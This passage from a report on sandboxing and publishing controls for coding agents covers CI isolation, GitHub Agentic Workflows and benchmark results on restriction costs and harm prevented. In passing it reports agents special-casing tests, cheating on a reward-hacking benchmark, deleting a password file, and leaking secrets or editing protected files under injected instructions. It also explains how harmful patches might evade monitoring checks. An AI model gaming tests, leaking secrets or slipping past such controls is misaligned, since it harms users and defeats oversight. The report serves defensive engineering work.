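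| Earlier version of the check | Edited tests or recipes affecting the result | The team forgets to restore one of the files | Changes that pass only with a new test or recipe |

These methods work well together. The agent adds tests freely, the automatic check uses the old versions of existing files, and an owner reviews any proposed edit to them. The `line_tax()` test that expects 33 cents would fail until its owner accepted the new value. Code that special-cases the tests can still get past all three protections, so the team also needs tests the agent hasn't seen and a reviewer who reads the code.

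### What a build can reach

Installing packages, compiling and testing can all run code from the proposed change. If a workflow triggered by `pull_request_target` fetches and builds an unreviewed pull request from an outsider, the outsider's code typically runs with all of the workflow's access (GitHub, 2026). GitHub traces multiple software supply-chain attacks to this mistake, and its standard tool for fetching code now blocks the common forms of it.

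Ordinary pull request workflows are safer for outside contributions. They get a read-only repository token and no other secrets, according to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*. GitHub has introduced a default policy that blocks `pull_request_target` in public repositories without their own policy, with enforcement set for December 2, 2026.

GitHub treats its own coding agent, Copilot, as an outside contributor. When Copilot pushes a change, GitHub Actions doesn't run until a person presses a button (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). GitHub advises inspecting the change first, especially any edits to workflow files.

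Requiring a person to approve the build delays the agent's work, because the tests don't run until someone approves them. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn this requirement off, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code from Copilot might then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. People can also approve a run out of habit, as they do with permission prompts. A team can more safely let a build start automatically if it has no secrets and no write access, because the code then has much less to misuse.

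### Separating the build from publishing

A safer arrangement keeps the code under test away from the credentials used to publish it. The CI service creates a new machine for each build and deletes it afterwards, along with any damage the code has done to it. The machine has a copy of the project but no keys to the repository, the package store or the live system.

Even disposable machines may share a cache, a store of downloaded packages and finished build steps that makes later builds faster. Harmful code could leave something in the cache that a trusted build later uses. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes one remedy, in which some workflows that outsiders can start can still read the main branch's cache but can no longer write to it.

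When the build ends, only its result and any error messages the agent needs should leave the build machine. A separate, trusted program then pushes the change and opens the pull request. It should publish the same patch, or list of changed lines, that it sent to be built, not files from the build machine, because the code could have altered those during the build. The program should treat the patch as text and never run it, because it holds the publishing key.

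This separation protects the keys, but it can't guarantee an accurate result. Tests often run in the same process as the code they test, so hostile code may be able to fake a pass.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows is a system for running coding agents inside GitHub Actions. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains the problem it had to solve. Programs in one Actions job normally share the same access, so an agent could read keys meant for other steps. GitHub designed the system on the assumption that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't. GitHub's *Security Architecture* and GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describe how a change becomes a pull request:

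1. The agent works in a container with permission to read the repository on GitHub but not to change it. A proxy outside the container holds the key for the model.
2. The agent asks for a pull request, and the system saves its commits as a patch. Nothing on GitHub changes yet.
3. After the agent has stopped, a second model searches the patch for leaked secrets and malicious code. It runs in a separate job without write access and can only pass or fail the patch.
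4. An ordinary program checks the patch against fixed limits. By default, it may change at most 100 files and be no larger than one megabyte.
5. Another job, which has write permission, applies the patch to a new branch, pushes the branch and opens the pull request.

The fixed checks also cover protected files, including package manifests, `CODEOWNERS`, agents' instruction files and everything in `.github`, where the workflows are. Depending on the settings, the system refuses a patch that changes one of these files, opens an issue (a discussion page) for a person to decide, or allows the change. Another setting requests a review and prevents automatic merging. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* cautions that a review request alone doesn't mean that a person has to approve the change, so the repository needs its own rule requiring approval.

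The documented list doesn't include test files or a `Makefile`, the recipe behind `make test`. A team can cover them with a separate allowlist. For the rounding fix, it might look like this:

```yaml
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    allowed-files:
      - services/billing/**
      - shared/money.py
      - tests/billing/test_tax_rounding.py
    protected-files: fallback-to-issue
```

The system refuses a patch that touches any other file, such as the old invoice test. The billing manifest is in an allowed folder but is also a protected file, so a change to it would go to a person.

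According to GitHub's *Triggering CI*, pull requests created with the default token don't start CI, so the build check doesn't run. This rule keeps workflows from triggering each other endlessly. To start CI, the team has to supply another token, which the publishing job uses to push an empty commit. Without that token, someone could merge the change before any build had run, unless the project requires the check.

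The stages limit what a compromised agent can do directly, but its patch still moves from one stage to the next. A harmful change that gets past the second model and the fixed checks becomes an ordinary-looking pull request. The design also can't correct a mistake in the permissions, such as a setting that gives the agent's job a powerful key.

### The rounding fix from edit to pull request

The billing agent has corrected `shared/money.py` and `invoice.py` on Ana's laptop. It has also written a test in which three lines with 33.6 cents of tax each must come to 101 cents. Suppose Ana's team runs its own publishing program on a server that the agent can't reach. The change then goes through these steps:

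1. The harness saves the edits as a patch and sends it to the publishing program. The agent couldn't push the change itself, because its sandbox has no network access.
2. The program compares the changed files with its allowlist, which covers the same three entries as the GitHub example. An edit to an old test would go to that test's owner.
3. The program starts a disposable machine without keys or network access. The machine already has the packages it needs, and its old tests and build recipe come from the main branch.
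4. The machine runs the new test on the old code. The test fails, as it should, because rounding each line first gives 102 cents.
5. The machine applies the whole patch and runs the build and all the tests. The invoice tests pass, but a refund test fails. Ana had added it to the main branch after the agent's request mentioned the refund script, which now sends the payment service a fraction of a cent.
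6. The program passes the error to the agent and deletes the machine. The agent asks for access to `tools/refunds.py`. Ana approves that one edit and adds the file to the program's allowlist, and the agent rounds the refund before the script sends it.
7. The program builds the new patch on a fresh machine, and every test passes.
8. The program pushes that patch to a new branch and opens a pull request. Its key allows this, but the main branch's rules stop it from merging.

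The pull request lists the four changed files and the build result, and it goes to the owner of the shared library for review. The owner can check whether other code relied on the old rounding, which the tests might not cover.

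## What do the restrictions cost, and what harm do they prevent?

Security restrictions make coding agents fail more tasks and spend more on the tasks they finish. In the largest measurement, all 12 pairings of model and harness did worse under a strict policy. Restrictions also prevent harm in experiments, sometimes all of it, but those experiments are small and most of them change several restrictions at once, so the benefits are much less well known than the drawbacks.

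### Boundary-Bench

*Permission Denied*, published in August 2026, introduced Boundary-Bench, which gives agents the same tasks under increasingly strict policies. It uses the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which agents carry out by typing commands. The tasks include compiling programs, recovering lost work in Git and setting up web servers. Each of the 12 pairings attempted every task three times under each of three policies, for a total of 9,612 trials.

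Under the open policy, the agent runs as the computer's administrator, can write anywhere and can reach the whole internet. The middle policy changes only the account, so the agent runs as an ordinary user. The strictest policy adds limits of three kinds:

| | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Writing in the working folders, temporary folders and the harness's own folders | Writing in the operating system's folders and the rest of the home folder |
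| Network | 205 domains, such as package stores and code hosts, and the service that runs the model | All other domains |
| Privileges | Running programs as an ordinary user | Becoming administrator, changing firewall rules and similar operations |

The file rule resembles the default sandboxes of Codex and Claude Code, and like them it doesn't limit reading. The operating system enforces all three kinds of rule. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it learns of a limit only when a command fails with an ordinary error. Knowing the rules in advance might reduce wasted effort, but the study didn't test this.

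Under the strictest policy, success rates fell for all 12 pairings, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. The table shows five of the pairings. Costs are for one attempt at all 89 tasks.

| Model and harness | Success, open policy | Success, ordinary user | Success, strictest policy | Cost, open to strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | $46.20 to $123.49 |
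| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | $45.59 to $58.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | $215.26 to $290.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | $13.28 to $15.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | $113.89 to $138.21 |

Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose by far the most, by about 87 cents a task. For most teams, the additional failures would probably matter more than the extra cost. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since the study, which may perform better under the restrictions.

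Some of the loss was unavoidable, because seven tasks are impossible under the strictest policy. Six require the agent to install or configure something in a read-only folder, and the seventh needs a file from a blocked website. The researchers showed that the other 82 tasks can be solved within the rules. On those, agents still did worse:

| Outcome on the 82 solvable tasks | Open policy | Ordinary user | Strictest policy |
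|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

The agents seldom gave up. About 59% of the added failures were timeouts and 37% were wrong solutions. Successful restricted runs lasted 13% longer and used 26% more tokens (the units of text that model companies charge for) than successful runs of the same task by the same pairing under the open policy.

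A few failures were caused by faulty tests. In one task, the agent has to build the database program SQLite and make it available to run. Many agents built it correctly in a folder they could write to, but the test checked only the location where an administrator would install it. Under the strictest policy, no run passed until the researchers corrected the test. After that, 80.6% passed. A team that restricts an agent's folders should check that its tests don't require files in places the agent can't write to.

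### Where the cost falls

Terminal-Bench supplies a reference solution for each task. Under the strictest policy, 50 of these solutions still worked and the researchers had to rewrite 32. Nearly all of the cost fell on the tasks whose solutions had broken:

| | Success, open policy | Success, strictest policy | Average cost compared with the open policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tasks whose reference solution broke | 70.3% | 54.5% | 2.59 times |
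| 50 tasks whose reference solution still worked | 73.8% | 71.8% | 1.14 times |

The two-point drop on the 50 tasks could be due to chance. A team can use this result to estimate how much a policy will reduce an agent's performance before applying it. If the usual build and tests work inside the sandbox without changes, the policy will probably have little effect.

The agents spent most of the extra money on workarounds. GPT-5.6 Luna attempted one compiling task 100 times under the open policy and 100 times under the strictest. It succeeded in about 84% of runs under each, but the median cost was 2.9 times as high under the strictest policy. On a task that involved training an image classifier, the median cost tripled and the success rate fell from 90% to 29%. On both tasks, the agents usually abandoned the blocked route and either built the tools they needed from source code or looked for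 substitute data.

The records of blocked actions give some idea of which rules got in the way. Of the 2,051 trials under the strictest policy with complete records, 675 had at least one blocked action, and some had more than one kind:

| Rule | Trials with a blocked action | Blocked actions | Average per affected trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 500 | 5,250 | 10.5 |
| Privileges | 283 | 392 | 1.4 |
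| Files | 158 | 158 | 1.0 |

Based on these counts, folder limits seem to disrupt agents' work the least of the three. Agents ran into them least often and never repeated a blocked write. But agents, or the programs they started, often retried blocked network requests, in one case 86 times for the same destination.

A count of blocked actions doesn't measure how much the restrictions hinder an agent, since one blocked write can rule out a whole approach. The count also misses cases where an agent expects a limit and avoids it, although the detour may take a lot of extra work. Read-only folders are the reason six of the seven impossible tasks can't be done. Of the 32 broken reference solutions, the paper attributes 26 at least partly to the file and privilege rules, which it lists together, and 17 at least partly to the network rules.

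On the solvable tasks, the middle policy, which takes away the administrator account, lowered success by 5.6 points, and all the remaining rules together lowered it by another 1.8. An ordinary user usually can't write in the operating system's folders either, so some of the 5.6-point loss may come from restricted writing. Isolating that effect would require running the tasks with the file rule alone.

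*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) gives more direct evidence, though on a much smaller scale. The sandbox it tested cut off the network and made certain files read-only. In 24 runs of ordinary tasks, all 12 that needed the network failed, and all 12 local ones succeeded, so the file rule had no measurable downside on the local tasks. Singh and Srinivasa wrote the tasks themselves, all of them simple, and tested only one small model.

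Ana's rounding fix is more like those local tasks than like many in Terminal-Bench, because her laptop already has the tools the fix needs. But her write scope is narrower than Boundary-Bench's, which covers the whole working folder. A scope that leaves out a necessary file can stop the agent from finishing. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, a fixed narrow scope blocked legitimate work that agents could do once they could request temporary access.

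Boundary-Bench also uses only one collection of tasks, and with three trials per task, small differences between models may be due to chance. It didn't measure security, so it can't show how much harm the strictest policy would have prevented in exchange for the lower success rate.

### Enforced policies with smaller losses

Some enforced policies reduce task success less than Boundary-Bench's strictest level does, though most of the evidence comes from tasks other than coding. Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy, lowered success on AgentDojo's office, banking and travel tasks from 79.4% to 76.3% when there was no attack. Under attack, success rose from 54.0% to 61.3%, according to Singh and Srinivasa's summary of its results. Injected instructions can disrupt the user's task as well as cause harm, so blocking them can help the agent finish.

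CaMeL is a more restrictive design in which one model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out, while another reads untrusted text but can't change that program. Singh and Srinivasa report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent.

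CaMeL also needs more preparation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL worked reasonably well only when every tool came with a description of its output format, because the model has to write its program before it sees any output. Writing the program first probably suits a banking tool better than a build, where the agent often can't plan the repair until it has read the error.

Among coding agents, enforced rules sometimes came with better results. Do and colleagues compared Progent's enforced policies with rules written into the prompt:

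| Share of tasks the agent failed | OpenHands | smolagents |
|---|---|---|
| No added rules | 40.1% | 32.1% |
| Rules in the prompt | 46.9% | 44.0% |
| Rules enforced by Progent | 30.1% | 29.0% |

One possible explanation is that an agent with fewer permitted actions has fewer ways to go wrong. The hand-written policies also fitted the tasks well. A language model classified each task as failed or not, and its labels matched human judgments in only 72% of a sample, so the smaller differences may not be real.

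Another way to reduce the burden of restrictions is to let the agent make changes but hold them for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It also asks the user before the agent accesses sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%), and users had to respond to fewer requests. On 11 tasks in which a command had hidden destructive effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still awaiting approval, so the user could reject them.

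### The cost of repeated builds

None of these studies measured the time and tokens used by the build check, which depend mainly on how long a project takes to build and how often the agent has to try again. Ana's change needed two full builds before the pull request, one that exposed the refund problem and one that passed. If the CI service builds it again before merging, that makes three. If each build took ten minutes, an invented figure, the checks would take half an hour, although Ana could do other work in the meantime. The agent also uses more tokens each time it reads an error and tries again.

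A sandbox can make builds more expensive, as the compiling task in Boundary-Bench showed, or stop them. Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing file access or of flaws that could let them do so. Badly fitting sandboxes played a part in 41 of these, including some in which the sandbox blocked a project's build or tests. Harnesses often respond to such failures by offering to run the command without the sandbox, and repeated offers lead some users to turn the sandbox off.

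### Measured reductions in harm

The best test of a folder limit would compare the same agents on the same tasks with only that limit changed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) comes close. It measures how often agents cheat, for example by using stored answers instead of doing the task. In one version, agents could read only the files the task required and write only to an output folder and a scratch folder. These limits lowered the rate of cheating from 6.5% to 4.1%, and to 0.8% when combined with three other measures, such as checking each step. However, the limits covered reading as well as writing, and the benchmark measured cheating rather than harms such as deleting someone's files.

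Singh and Srinivasa also measured harm, using tasks that contained hostile instructions. Without restrictions, the agent disclosed a secret in six of 36 runs and changed a protected file in another six. With the sandbox, it did neither. The researchers then allowed approved uploads through a program outside the sandbox. All the ordinary tasks succeeded again, but the agent disclosed a secret in four of the 36 runs with hostile instructions. It changed no protected files. In this small test, the file limits prevented unwanted changes without visibly hindering useful work, but the network limits had to block useful work to stop the disclosures.

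The true rate of harm could be several percent, even though none of the 36 runs caused any. If 8% of runs caused harm, 36 independent runs would still have about a 5% chance of showing none. These runs were also not independent, because they were 18 tasks, each performed twice, which makes the evidence weaker. A follow-up with OpenShell, a sandbox made by others, had a similar result. Harm fell from 10 of 12 runs to none, and success on ordinary tasks fell from four of four to two of four.

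*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested the limits against prepared attacks. Adding an operating-system sandbox to a set of approval rules lowered the share of successful attacks from 30.8% to 7.7%. Most of that comparison relied on predictions of what the sandbox would do. When Jing actually ran 66 of the cases, the overall rate was almost the same (7.6%), but many individual cases came out differently. The complete system also refused 11.1% of harmless actions.

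In *Names Are Not Objects*, a command sandbox stopped four of ten attacks. All four depended on a program acting outside the workspace. The other six used files inside the workspace or indirect writes. The paper's own broker blocked seven attacks and held the other three for a person to review.

Attack tests measure what happens when something goes wrong, but not how often it does. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave three agents opportunities to make forbidden network requests during ordinary coding tasks. With a filter in place, only five of 90 runs included an attempt, all by the same agent, and the filter blocked every one. Without the filter, forbidden requests got through in seven of 45 runs. The two groups also had different instruction files, so the filter may not explain the whole difference. The test limited network requests, not folder access, but it suggests that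 in most sessions agents don't attempt anything a restriction would block.

### How much reported harm a folder limit could prevent

Zhong, Liao and colleagues' reports, which date from February 2024 to March 2026, show where the harm occurred. In 207 of them, an agent had caused harm or someone had demonstrated a way to make it do so. Where the location was known, 42% involved harm outside the project:

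| Location of the harm | Share | Would a limit on writing help? |
|---|---|---|
| System files | 15% | Yes |
| The user's other files | 14% | Yes |
| Secrets outside the project | 13% | Rarely; a leak requires only reading |
| Inside the project | 58% | Only for protected paths |

A limit on writing could therefore have prevented at most about 29% of the harm in these reports. That 29% includes wiped drives and home folders, which are among the worst losses, so its share of the damage may be larger. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was at least partly permanent. Like other public reports, these don't show how often agents cause harm. A limit on writing also wouldn't have stopped Claude Code from deleting the password file in Qu and colleagues' clean-up task.

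### Weighing the two

Whether a restriction is worth its cost depends on that missing rate. Let *p* be the chance, per task, of a loss that the restriction would prevent, *L* the size of that loss and *c* the restriction's cost per task. The restriction is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*.

Suppose a restriction adds $1 to the cost of each task and makes one more task in ten fail, and each failure takes $50 of a programmer's time to fix. Then *c*, the restriction's cost per task, is $1 + 0.1 × $50 = $6. If each loss would be $6,000, the restriction breaks even when it prevents one loss in every 1,000 tasks. The prices are invented, but the added model cost and failure rate are roughly what Boundary-Bench found for its strictest policy. A folder limit that fits the task should cost less and so break even at a lower rate of harm.

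Boundary-Bench is large enough to make *c* fairly easy to estimate, at least for tasks like its own. None of the experiments on harm gives a usable value of *p*, because in most of them researchers planted the danger so that they could observe it. If agents caused a serious loss once in 1,000 ordinary tasks, the 36 unrestricted runs in Singh and Srinivasa's experiment would almost certainly have contained none without the hostile instructions. At that rate, about three losses would be expected in Boundary-Bench's 3,204 trials under the open policy, but the test machines held nothing of value and nobody counted losses.
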